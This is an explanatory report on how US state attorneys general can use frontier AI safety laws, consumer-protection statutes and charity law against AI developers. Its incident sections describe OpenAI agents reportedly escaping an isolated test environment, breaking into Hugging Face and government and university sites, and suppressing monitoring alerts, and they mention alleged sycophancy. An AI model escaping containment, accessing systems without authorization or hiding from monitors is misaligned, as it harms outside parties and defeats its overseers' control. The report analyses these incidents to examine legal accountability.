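# What state attorneys general can do to frontier AI developers: audits, cost recovery and suits on residents' behalf

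## Attorneys general, frontier AI laws and the incidents of 2026

A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of an American state. The office advises the state's agencies and defends them in court. It can investigate companies, sue them in the state's name and settle with them. In most states voters elect the attorney general, who therefore does not answer to the governor. Over the past year attorneys general have used their powers against the companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. California, New York and Illinois have enacted safety laws for those companies and left most of the enforcement to the attorney general. In other states, attorneys general rely mainly on older laws against deceptive business practices, although New Mexico's attorney general has announced a bill that would go further.

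### What the office can do

An attorney general who suspects a company usually begins by collecting evidence. On 24 August 2026 the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena ordering OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to produce documents. The office wanted to find out whether the company had broken Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

A cease-and-desist letter is quicker but weaker, because it compels nothing by itself. If the company refuses, the attorney general has to persuade a judge to order compliance. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent such a letter to xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, demanding that it stop users from creating sexual images of children and of people who had not consented. State AG Report's *AGs Step Up AI Accountability* describes that letter alongside an Arizona investigation of similar conduct. Some offices also sue technology companies,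 and the New Mexico Department of Justice's *2024 Annual Report* mentions continuing suits against Meta and Snap. Most attorneys general can also prosecute at least some crimes. In April 2026 Florida's James Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after prosecutors read a campus gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026).

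Attorneys general often act together, but each represents only one state. Eight of them coordinated lawsuits over ChatGPT's effects on its users, but each filed separately in a state court, according to Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek report that draws on Reuters. Joint action lets the offices share work and puts more pressure on the company, but it does not create a national enforcer. If a law gives California's attorney general a new power, Alabama's attorney general does not gain it.

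### Whom the frontier laws cover

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and rewrote it in early 2026, largely in California's terms. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain nearly identical definitions.

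Each law defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. That count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the training into stages. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

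The heavier duties fall on large developers, as do the civil penalties for breaking the safety duties, which are capped at $1 million or $3 million per violation. The compute threshold keeps this group small, since a great many companies take in more than $500 million a year. Mondaq reports that only a handful of models exceeded the threshold when Illinois acted, and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Developers can't easily avoid these laws by locating elsewhere. New York's law, for instance, applies to any model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, which includes any model on general sale.

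Nearly everything in the three laws hangs on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

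- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, where the conduct is a cyberattack or would, if a human had done it, be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including theft by false pretense);
- evades the control of its developer or its user.

The definition excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that the public can already get, in substantially similar form, from somewhere other than a foundation model. It also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

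A risk has to meet both halves of the test. If an unsupervised model could plausibly carry out a cyberattack that caused $900 million in damage but hurt no one, that risk would fall outside the definition, however badly the developer managed it. But because the laws apply to risks, a developer has to assess and manage them even if no disaster has happened.

### What developers have to disclose

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework. The plan must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. The company must review the plan at least once a year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

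A frontier developer publishes a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers report basic information, such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. Large developers also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A model still in training or internal testing may have no such report, because the report is tied to release. But large developers also periodically send a state office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in internal use.

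Developers must also report critical safety incidents, and the three laws list four kinds. Two require death or bodily injury, one from tampering with a model's weights (the numerical parameters set during training) and the other from loss of control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

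The California and Illinois laws protect whistleblowers, but New York's does not. In those two states, a developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for critical-incident risk who report to the attorney general a violation or a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk. Large developers there must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Mondaq attributes whistleblower protection to all three laws, but the New York amending bill has no such section, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the final act omits it.

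The statutes and the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) show that the dates and addressees also differ.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework duty from 1 January 2028 |
| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief |
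| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |

In all three states, if an incident puts people in imminent danger of being killed or seriously injured, the developer has only 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority, such as the police. Ordinary incident reports go directly to the attorney general only in Illinois. In New York, the financial regulator may pass them on (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

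Lawyers call these disclosure rules, as in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). None of the three laws sets a maximum level of risk or requires a developer to get state approval of a model's safety before training or releasing it. The developer chooses its own thresholds and precautions, discloses them to the public and the state, and faces a penalty if it misstates them or departs from its own plan. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains this approach on the grounds that frontier companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise and governments lack the evidence to write good detailed rules. So the state asks for the evidence and checks the companies' claims.

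The checking is the weak part. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy group's critique, objected that enforcement would have to rest on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. That understates the law a little, since incident reports and internal-risk summaries do reach a state office. But the developer writes both, and SB 53 requires no outsider to confirm them. (Illinois will require an annual independent audit from 2028.)

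### The incidents that brought attorneys general in

The events of 2026 tested the point sooner than anyone drafting these laws could have planned for. The events involved AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each step.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment that was meant to be isolated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably been responsible. In a letter of 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen counterparts alleged that the agents also got into four other services, which they did not name, and that OpenAI did not know the agents had escaped until Hugging Face had detected the intrusion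 and gone to the FBI. These allegations come from possible plaintiffs who relied on press coverage and company statements, and no court has examined them.

The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records, to protect employees who spoke up, and to stop the type of test that led to the break-in until it could show that it could run them safely. They also suggested that the company might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company took their questions seriously, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. Alabama issued its subpoena three weeks later.

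Unlike Hugging Face, the University of New Mexico apparently did not notice that anything was wrong. On 25 and 26 May, OpenAI agents repeatedly tried and failed to retrieve an archival photograph of a tuberculosis treatment center from the university's digital library. Transluce, an AI research lab, published an account of the episode on 23 September. The university then said that its investigation had found no sign of compromised systems or data, as Source NM's *New Mexico AG Torrez urges Congress for AI regulation* reported. According to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general and state lawmaker announce push*, state officials later said that both the university and the attorney general's office had learned of the attempts from a *New York Times* article, four months after they happened.

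OpenAI told the *Times* that it had contacted the university. Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, asked the university's chief information officer whether it had, and wrote to OpenAI requesting documents. He described the request as one for voluntary cooperation but reserved the right to sue under the state's Unfair Practices Act. The date OpenAI discovered the attempts matters because reporting deadlines in the frontier laws run from the developer's knowledge, but neither KANW nor Source NM gives it. Under SB 53, the only one of the three laws then in force, any report would have gone to an office in California, and a failed attempt that hurt no one may not have been reportable.

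The longest notification delay with a known end date was in Australia. On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained access to public and non-public files on a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the responsible agency twelve weeks later, on 10 September. According to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*, Australian officials said that the portal held no individual medical information and that the underlying Medicare systems were unharmed. OpenAI found no sign of access to patient records. No American attorney general has authority over an Australian portal, but the case is evidence of how OpenAI handled notification when the affected party was a national government.

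More disclosures followed within days. On 25 September OpenAI said that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with federal websites, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026). According to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*, a Russian account of the AP report, Transluce also found unwanted activity on government websites in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York, but could not firmly tie all of it to OpenAI.

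On 24 September a bipartisan group of attorneys general asked Congress for federal safety rules that would leave state powers in place. *AGs Push Congress To Regulate AI But Not Preempt State Laws* (Steele, 2026) puts the signatories at nearly half of the country's attorneys general. EFE's *Veinticinco estados de EE.UU. instan al Congreso a regular la inteligencia artificial* reports 25 states but lists 24, plus the District of Columbia and American Samoa. Only Oklahoma appears both on that list and on the August letter, so 38 states signed one or the other. Infobae's *Una coalición de fiscales estatales de EEUU pide al Congreso una regulación* (2026), citing Politico, reports that New York was investigating OpenAI over possible risks to consumers and that California was examining the Hugging Face attack.

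### Four questions for a state

"Accountability", as officials use the word in these cases, covers four different problems, and a power that solves one may not help with the others.

New Mexico learned from a newspaper about the danger it faced. A state can find out sooner through incident reports, subpoenas and independent audits, which differ in how much they depend on the developer's honesty.

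The state can punish a company with a civil penalty even if nobody was harmed, provided the company broke a duty that the law imposes.

The state needs a way to recover its own costs from attacks. The University of New Mexico had to investigate one that failed. A successful attack could occupy technicians, lawyers and emergency staff for months, and a penalty with a fixed ceiling is not based on what that work costs.

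If an agent had taken residents' medical records, a penalty paid into state funds would not compensate them. None of the three frontier laws lets residents sue over a breach of its safety duties, so the attorney general would need another legal ground to recover money on their behalf.

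## The consumer-protection model that states already use

Attorneys general usually sue under a consumer-protection statute, a general state law against unfair or deceptive business practices. Every state has one. Legislatures passed most of them in the 1960s and 1970s with door-to-door salesmen and used-car dealers in mind, but wrote them broadly enough that an attorney general can apply them to new products without waiting for new legislation. By December 2026, at least eleven states had used such laws to sue OpenAI. To win, each state has to show that what the company did was an unfair or deceptive business practice. That's fairly easy when a chatbot gives children dangerous advice, but much harder when an agent breaks into somebody else's server.

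### Deception and unfairness

Many states take their definitions, wholly or partly, from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency. By the FTC's test, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- the company makes a statement, leaves something out or behaves in a way that is likely to mislead consumers;
- those consumers are interpreting it reasonably in the circumstances;
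- the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

Unfairness has a separate test, which Congress wrote into federal law in 1994:

- the practice causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury;
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

Suppose a developer advertises that an outside laboratory tests all its models, and no laboratory does. That is deception, even if the models are harmless, as long as buyers care about the testing. If the developer makes no claims about its product but sells a chatbot that leaks users' medical questions, an attorney general would have to argue that the practice was unfair.

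Neither test requires the state to prove that the company meant to mislead or hurt anyone. Because likely harm is enough, the state also doesn't have to identify a resident who lost money, as private plaintiffs often must. Since 2004, for example, Californians have been able to sue under their state's Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property themselves, but the attorney general doesn't have to meet that condition.

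State laws vary a good deal around this core. California's Unfair Competition Law covers any business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. To count as "fraudulent", a practice need only be likely to deceive members of the public. The "unlawful" category lets the attorney general base an unfair-competition claim on a violation of another law, such as a computer-crime statute. The meaning of "unfair" is less settled. Some California appeal courts weigh the practice's harm against its usefulness, some follow the federal test, and others look for a policy that the legislature has already declared.

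New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act is narrower. It defines a deceptive practice as a false or misleading statement that may deceive someone and that a business knowingly makes in connection with the sale, lease, rental or loan of goods or services. A business counts as knowing if reasonable diligence would have revealed the falsehood. The Act also forbids unconscionable practices, such as exploiting a customer's inexperience to a grossly unfair degree, but these too must be connected to a sale or similar transaction. The state can collect penalties only for willful violations. JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* (2026) reports a maximum of $5,000 per violation.

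### From a complaint to a judgment

A case may begin with a resident's complaint. Arizona's attorney general, for example, takes consumer-fraud complaints through a website, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. Other cases begin with a news story or the office's own investigation. When the New Mexico Department of Justice investigated Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, it set up decoy accounts in the names of children aged 14 and younger, and adults used the platforms to solicit sex from those accounts.

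The office then needs the company's own records. To get them, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which is an order for documents or testimony. An attorney general can issue one before filing suit, usually without a judge's approval. The company can ask a court to narrow or cancel the order, and if the company ignores it, the attorney general has to ask a court to enforce it. A company with good lawyers can therefore slow an investigation considerably.

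California used a similar tool, an investigative subpoena, on OpenAI in October 2026 and sued the company on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI had by then admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), that is more than months of voluntary public disclosure and outside research had revealed. The number is the company's own, and it doesn't mean 80 successful break-ins. The attorney general's office, which has the power to compel answers, obtained this figure even though California accuses OpenAI of stonewalling.

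A settlement with a multistate group of attorneys general may require a company to change its practices nationwide, even where state laws differ, as Mondaq notes. In August 2026, Meta settled with nearly every state over social media's effects on teenagers. The Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports a settlement of $18 billion, while the Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026) reports $17 billion. Meta also agreed to stronger safety measures for children and then urged its competitors to adopt similar ones.

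A company that settles often denies wrongdoing, promises specific changes and pays some money, and the state can go back to court if the company breaks its promises. If the case doesn't settle and the state wins, the main remedies a court can order include an injunction, which requires the company to stop or change a practice, and restitution, which returns money to people who lost it through the violation. Restitution works well for customers who paid for something under false pretenses, but badly for people who never paid the company. The University of New Mexico, for instance, had to investigate OpenAI's agents, but OpenAI can't return what the university spent because the money didn't go to OpenAI.

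A civil penalty goes to the state instead. IBTimes Australia's *Meta Hit With Record $25 Billion Penalty in New Mexico* reports that New Mexico's constitution directs such money to the education system.

### How a $5,000 cap became $375 million

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, alleging that the company had misrepresented how safe its platforms were for children and had designed them in ways that exposed children to sexual exploitation. At the six-week trial in Santa Fe, the state's lawyers compared Meta's public assurances about teenagers' safety with its internal research. Meta's lawyer Kevin Huff told the jury that the state had to prove that Meta lied intentionally and had no witness or document to prove it. On 24 March 2026, after a day of deliberation, the jury found that Meta had willfully violated the state's Unfair Practices Act through both unfair or deceptive practices and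 unconscionable ones.

Dinzeo, Hughes and Swift (2026), in *Meta faces $375m penalty as jury finds liability*, explain how each side of the courtroom arrived at its number. The state started from the average number of teenage users in New Mexico, 208,700, and treated each teenager as one violation on each of the two counts. At $5,000 a violation, that comes to about $2.09 billion. The jury accepted the method but settled on 37,500 violations per count:

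37,500 violations × 2 counts × $5,000 = $375 million.

That makes 75,000 violations at the maximum penalty. *State of New Mexico v. Meta*, from the New Mexico Department of Justice, gives the same total. (Quartz reports 37,500 violations and $375 million without the doubling, but 37,500 maximum penalties would come to half that amount.) The 37,500 was the jury's estimate of how many New Mexico teenagers Meta's conduct may have affected, about 18% of the state's figure. Juror Linda Payton said the jury compromised on the number of teenagers but chose the maximum penalty for each, WTOP (2026) reported.

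So the cap limited the penalty for each violation, but the jury had great freedom in deciding how many violations there were. The jury in a second New Mexico case against Meta had similar freedom. The state had sued in 2021 over what Facebook told users about their data, after the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtained information from millions of profiles. In September 2026 a jury found 26 of 29 statements by Meta and its leaders misleading. According to *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026), the jury multiplied those statements by their potential audience in New Mexico and counted more than 43 million violations in a state of 2.1 million people.

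| | Child-safety case | Privacy case |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | December 2023 | 2021 |
| Unit of violation | An affected teenager, on each of two counts | A misleading statement, for each person who may have seen it |
| Violations | 75,000 | More than 43 million |
| Maximum at $5,000 each | $375 million | More than $219 billion |
| State's request | More than $2 billion | $35–40 billion |
| Penalty | $375 million | $25 billion |

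Judge Francis Mathew held that state law would justify the full $219 billion, but he awarded $25 billion, or roughly $570 per violation. Meta had argued for no more than $3.45 billion. Meta says it will appeal, and the penalty is to stay on hold during the appeal.

Meta's best argument is probably about how the violations were counted. Its lawyers pointed out that the jury had not found that any New Mexican saw the statements, let alone suffered from them. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, told Knauth and Novak Jones that this was the most vulnerable part of the judgment. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University objected to counting the same person more than once: "How many times can a single person be duped by the same entity?"

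In a 1973 case about encyclopedia salesmen, California's Supreme Court counted violations by the number of people who heard the false statements, not the number of statements. Under that rule, New Mexico's maximum penalty would have been $7 billion for its 1.4 million active Facebook users, or $10.5 billion for its whole population. Both figures are less than half of what Mathew awarded. Six other states settled related claims for even less, a combined $459.2 million, according to Business Today's *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case* (2026).

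In a second phase of the child-safety case, held without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August 2026 that Meta's platforms were also a public nuisance. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to address the harm and to make changes that will stay in force for five years (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*). That brought the total to $942 million. The changes include a monthly limit on minors' use, an end to overnight notifications for them, and public compliance reports to the court twice a year.

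Biedscheid refused some of what the state wanted most. He would not order changes to Meta's recommendation algorithm or to features such as infinite scroll, partly because of the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. He also declined to require stricter age checks. He wrote that "regulatory solutions to these problems" belong to the executive and legislative branches. Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that Raúl Torrez, the attorney general, thought the judge had misapplied federal law on age checks but agreed that the next step was legislation. Meta said after each ruling that it would appeal, and Torrez expected the appeals to take months, if not years.

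On 23 September 2026 Torrez and two allies announced a plan to raise the cap from $5,000 to $50,000 per violation, with tiers based on the harm and possibly higher penalties when a company targets children or people with disabilities. The proposal, called the Consumer Protection and Fair Pricing Act, is planned for the 2027 legislative session and has not yet been filed as a bill. Torrez said that the legislature last updated the law in 1970 and that the $375 million verdict would have been around $3 billion if the cap had been adjusted for inflation, according to Source NM's *New Mexico Democrats propose revamped consumer protection, digital safety laws* (2026).

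With the new cap, the penalty for the same 75,000 violations could reach $3.75 billion. For the 43 million violations in the privacy case, it could exceed $2 trillion, more than Meta is worth, so a judge would have to cut it by even more than Mathew did. But if a court counted each AI incident as one violation, a penalty of either $5,000 or $50,000 would be too small to matter to a frontier developer. How courts count violations matters more than the cap, and the proposal as Torrez described it would change only the cap.

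### From Pieces to OpenAI

In September 2024 Texas reached the first state settlement over claims about a generative AI product. The company, Pieces Technologies of Dallas, sold software that summarized patients' records for hospital staff. It had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (how often the software made a serious error by inventing something) of less than one in 100,000. Texas investigators concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed to explain how it defined and calculated such figures and to tell customers about harmful uses of its products. Texas was applying ordinary deception law to a specific number, advertised for a product on sale to customers who would obviously care whether it was right.

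More states became involved over chatbots for the general public. A coalition of 44 attorneys general wrote to the major AI companies about how their systems interact with children. In May 2026, according to Mondaq, Pennsylvania used its Medical Practice Act to ask a court to stop an AI company from presenting its chatbot as a licensed psychiatrist. The case needed no new legal theory because the state already prohibited people without a license from claiming to have one.

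The investigations of xAI's Grok were less conventional because many of the people whom Grok's users undressed in fake images had presumably never bought anything from xAI. Their injury therefore did not depend on being misled as customers. California's demand that xAI stop was only a letter, so it does not settle how a court would treat a consumer-protection claim on behalf of people who were not customers.

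Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, says his state was the first to sue a frontier developer over its chatbot. He opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026, then filed a civil suit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The 83-page complaint alleges that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and reliability, and it also makes claims about violence, self-harm, addiction and the collection of children's data, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Florida sues OpenAI, claiming it's downplaying safety issues*. The criminal investigation concerns whether OpenAI bears responsibility for a shooting, but the civil suit can succeed on the narrower ground that the company misled its customers.

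Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October with the eight coordinated suits over ChatGPT (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Arizona's suit is typical in claiming that OpenAI hid design choices that customers would have wanted to know about. It alleges that the company made ChatGPT "uniquely sycophantic" to keep people using it, and concealed this. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman later that month under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, the statute it had used against Pieces. In an announcement carried by the Post Newspaper as *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026), the attorney general accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable without disclosing the risks.

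OpenAI says it keeps improving its safeguards. In Fox 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*, the company said that states should set standards for the entire industry, "not just one company". It can also point to the version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it introduced in August. The Associated Press noted that all the allegations in the eight October suits may concern events before its release, though the states doubt that the current version is any safer. Later improvements weaken the case for an injunction, though they don't excuse earlier deception.

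Some of the October suits also raise dangers beyond the chatbot. One refers to OpenAI's "cyberhacking agents", and Idaho writes of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". The states tie these dangers to consumer law by alleging that OpenAI misled people into believing that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. On that theory, the agents' behavior is evidence that a sales claim was false, even if the behavior isn't itself a violation.

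### An agent that attacks a stranger

California's suit tests the consumer-protection model more directly, because it concerns what OpenAI's agents did to outsiders during testing. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately left protections off its experimental models and, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The state also alleges that the company was assuring the public at the time that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. No court has ruled on these allegations.

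The statements about strict control are the easier part of the case. If OpenAI made them and the controls were not there, California can argue that the statements were likely to deceive the public, whoever owned the server that the agents attacked. The state also cites OpenAI's own early-October report that internally deployed agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI can reply that the statements were not material to consumers because nobody chooses a ChatGPT subscription based on how the company isolates its research environment. That argument is somewhat persuasive for a student who wants help with homework, but much less so for a business deciding whether to give OpenAI's agents access to its systems.

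But deception law is harder to use against a developer that has made no claims about its testing, although withholding an important fact can also be deceptive. The frontier laws help because they require large developers to publish safety frameworks, which contain statements that an attorney general can check.

If a developer has made no public claims, the state would need to allege an unfair practice. Hugging Face bought nothing from OpenAI in the July attack, and OpenAI's agents were not trying to sell it anything, but that would not necessarily defeat the claim. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld an FTC unfairness case against Neovi, whose software let fraudsters print checks drawn on strangers' bank accounts. The account holders had never dealt with Neovi, but they still counted as consumers, and the company's practice had caused their injury. A state that follows federal law could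 argue that an AI developer is likewise responsible when it exposes outsiders to harm.

Avoidability would be the state's strongest point under the three-part test, because people can't avoid an experiment they don't know about, and OpenAI has said that its agents used a previously unknown vulnerability along with stolen credentials. Injury would be harder to show. A court might hesitate to treat a hacked company's losses as an injury to consumers unless the attack also exposed users' data or interrupted a service they relied on. The state's case would be weaker still if the attack failed and hurt nobody.

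The two sides disagree most about how to weigh the benefits. Developers test dangerous models partly to find out how dangerous they are, and a state that made such tests too risky for developers could end up knowing less about the models. California argues in its nuisance claim that the potential harm outweighs the social value of *unsafe* testing, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports. That seems the right comparison, because the benefit at issue is whatever OpenAI gained by testing without adequate isolation and monitoring, presumably speed and money. OpenAI says that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If the whole industry has failed to contain its agents, that doesn't make the practice fair, but it may make it harder to prove that OpenAI had a reasonable alternative.

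California's statute suits this argument better than most, because its basic prohibition covers business practices generally and mentions neither consumers nor sales. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta, California's attorney general, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", and 80 losses of control look more like a practice than one does. The same theory would be harder to apply in New Mexico, because an agent that probes a library's website makes no statement in connection with a sale. Torrez would probably have to rely, as the October suits do, on what OpenAI told its paying customers.

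Even if unfairness covers the attack, the penalties may be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and it names two OpenAI entities. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each entity, the maximum would be $400,000. If it instead counted each Californian who encountered a misleading safety statement, one million people would bring the maximum to $5 billion. The state therefore has a strong financial reason to focus on what OpenAI said, although the public is mainly concerned with what its agents did. A court could issue an injunction requiring safer testing regardless of the number of violations. NPR reports that the state also wants monetary damages, but the complaint's title lists only abatement, an injunction, penalties and other equitable relief, so California seems unlikely to recover Hugging Face's losses.

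### The charity power behind OpenAI's restructuring

Two attorneys general had already influenced OpenAI's safety arrangements without alleging deception or unfairness. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, incorporated in Delaware and based in California. A charity's assets must serve its stated purpose, and the attorney general enforces that requirement because the public that benefits from the charity usually can't sue. When OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a company that could raise money more easily, it needed to know that neither Delaware's Kathy Jennings nor California's Rob Bonta would sue to stop it.

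On 28 October 2025, they agreed not to object, in exchange for conditions. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation also kept a safety and security committee that can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair can observe the company's board but not sit on it. OpenAI promised Delaware advance notice of significant changes to its governance, and promised California that it would remain in the state.

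No consumer-protection case against an AI company has yet produced anything like a power to halt a release. The attorneys general obtained that power by other means, before any injury and without having to count violations or identify a misled customer. However, the power belongs to a committee of the Foundation, not to them. Halting a release would not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which came from experimental models in testing.

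The leverage was also unusual because it depended on OpenAI's charitable origins and on a transaction that the company badly wanted to complete. Google, Meta and xAI have no charitable parent, so an attorney general could not demand the same conditions from them. Even when California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it did not use charity law again. It named the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant, but the title page of its complaint cites only the statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance.

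## What enacted frontier laws and pending bills give the attorney general

California, New York and Illinois have given their attorneys general a way to sue a frontier developer even if no customer was misled and no charity's assets are involved. The state has to show that a large developer broke one of a few specific duties, and can then ask a court for a civil penalty of up to $1 million or $3 million. The penalty clauses provide no other remedy. New Mexico's attorney general wants a law that does more, but so far he has only announced it.

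### What the state has to prove

California's penalty clause, which appears in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, covers four kinds of breach by a large frontier developer:

- failing to publish a required document or send it to the state, or producing one that does not comply with the law;
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about how the developer follows its own framework;
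- failing to report a critical safety incident;
- failing to follow its own frontier AI framework.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) lists the same four breaches. Illinois adds a fifth, failing to have the required annual audit. In all three states, the size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation was. California and Illinois let only the attorney general sue for the penalty. New York's clause lacks the word "only", but it gives the power to nobody else and rules out private suits.

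The state doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt. If a developer's framework promises that staff will review every alert about an AI agent within an hour, and the company lets alerts pile up for a week, the attorney general could seek a penalty even if the agents behaved perfectly that week. Under a consumer-protection statute, the state would also have to argue that the promise was likely to matter to customers, or that ignoring the alerts was likely to injure them.

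However, this power is limited by what the developer chooses to promise in its framework. It is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to review alerts "as appropriate" than a promise to review them within an hour.

Under the frontier laws, a developer that made a misleading statement has a defense if it acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. Consumer-protection law often has no such defense. For example, a company that told the public its test environment was sealed, and had good reason to believe it, would owe no penalty under the frontier laws if an agent then got out. But the frontier laws also make misleading statements easier to punish in one way, because they don't require the statement to be connected to a sale or likely to deceive consumers.

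New York also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person, company or factor was responsible for the harm. That should make little difference to whether a violation occurred, because a developer that reports an incident late has broken the rule no matter who caused the incident, but it could help the developer argue for a smaller penalty.

### What the penalty clauses leave out

None of the three clauses mentions an injunction. If an attorney general learned that a developer was about to repeat a dangerous test, the frontier law would let the state seek a penalty for past breaches but would not expressly let it ask a court to stop the test. New York's legislature originally included injunctions in the RAISE Act, but the 2026 rewrite left them out.

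An attorney general can still use other laws. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* expressly preserves remedies under existing law, and so does the Illinois Act. New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly or persistently breaking the law. In California, the "unlawful" branch of the Unfair Competition Law might allow an injunction for a breach of SB 53. California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI relied on older statutes instead of SB 53, which was a sensible choice because the state mainly wanted a court to change how the company tests its models.

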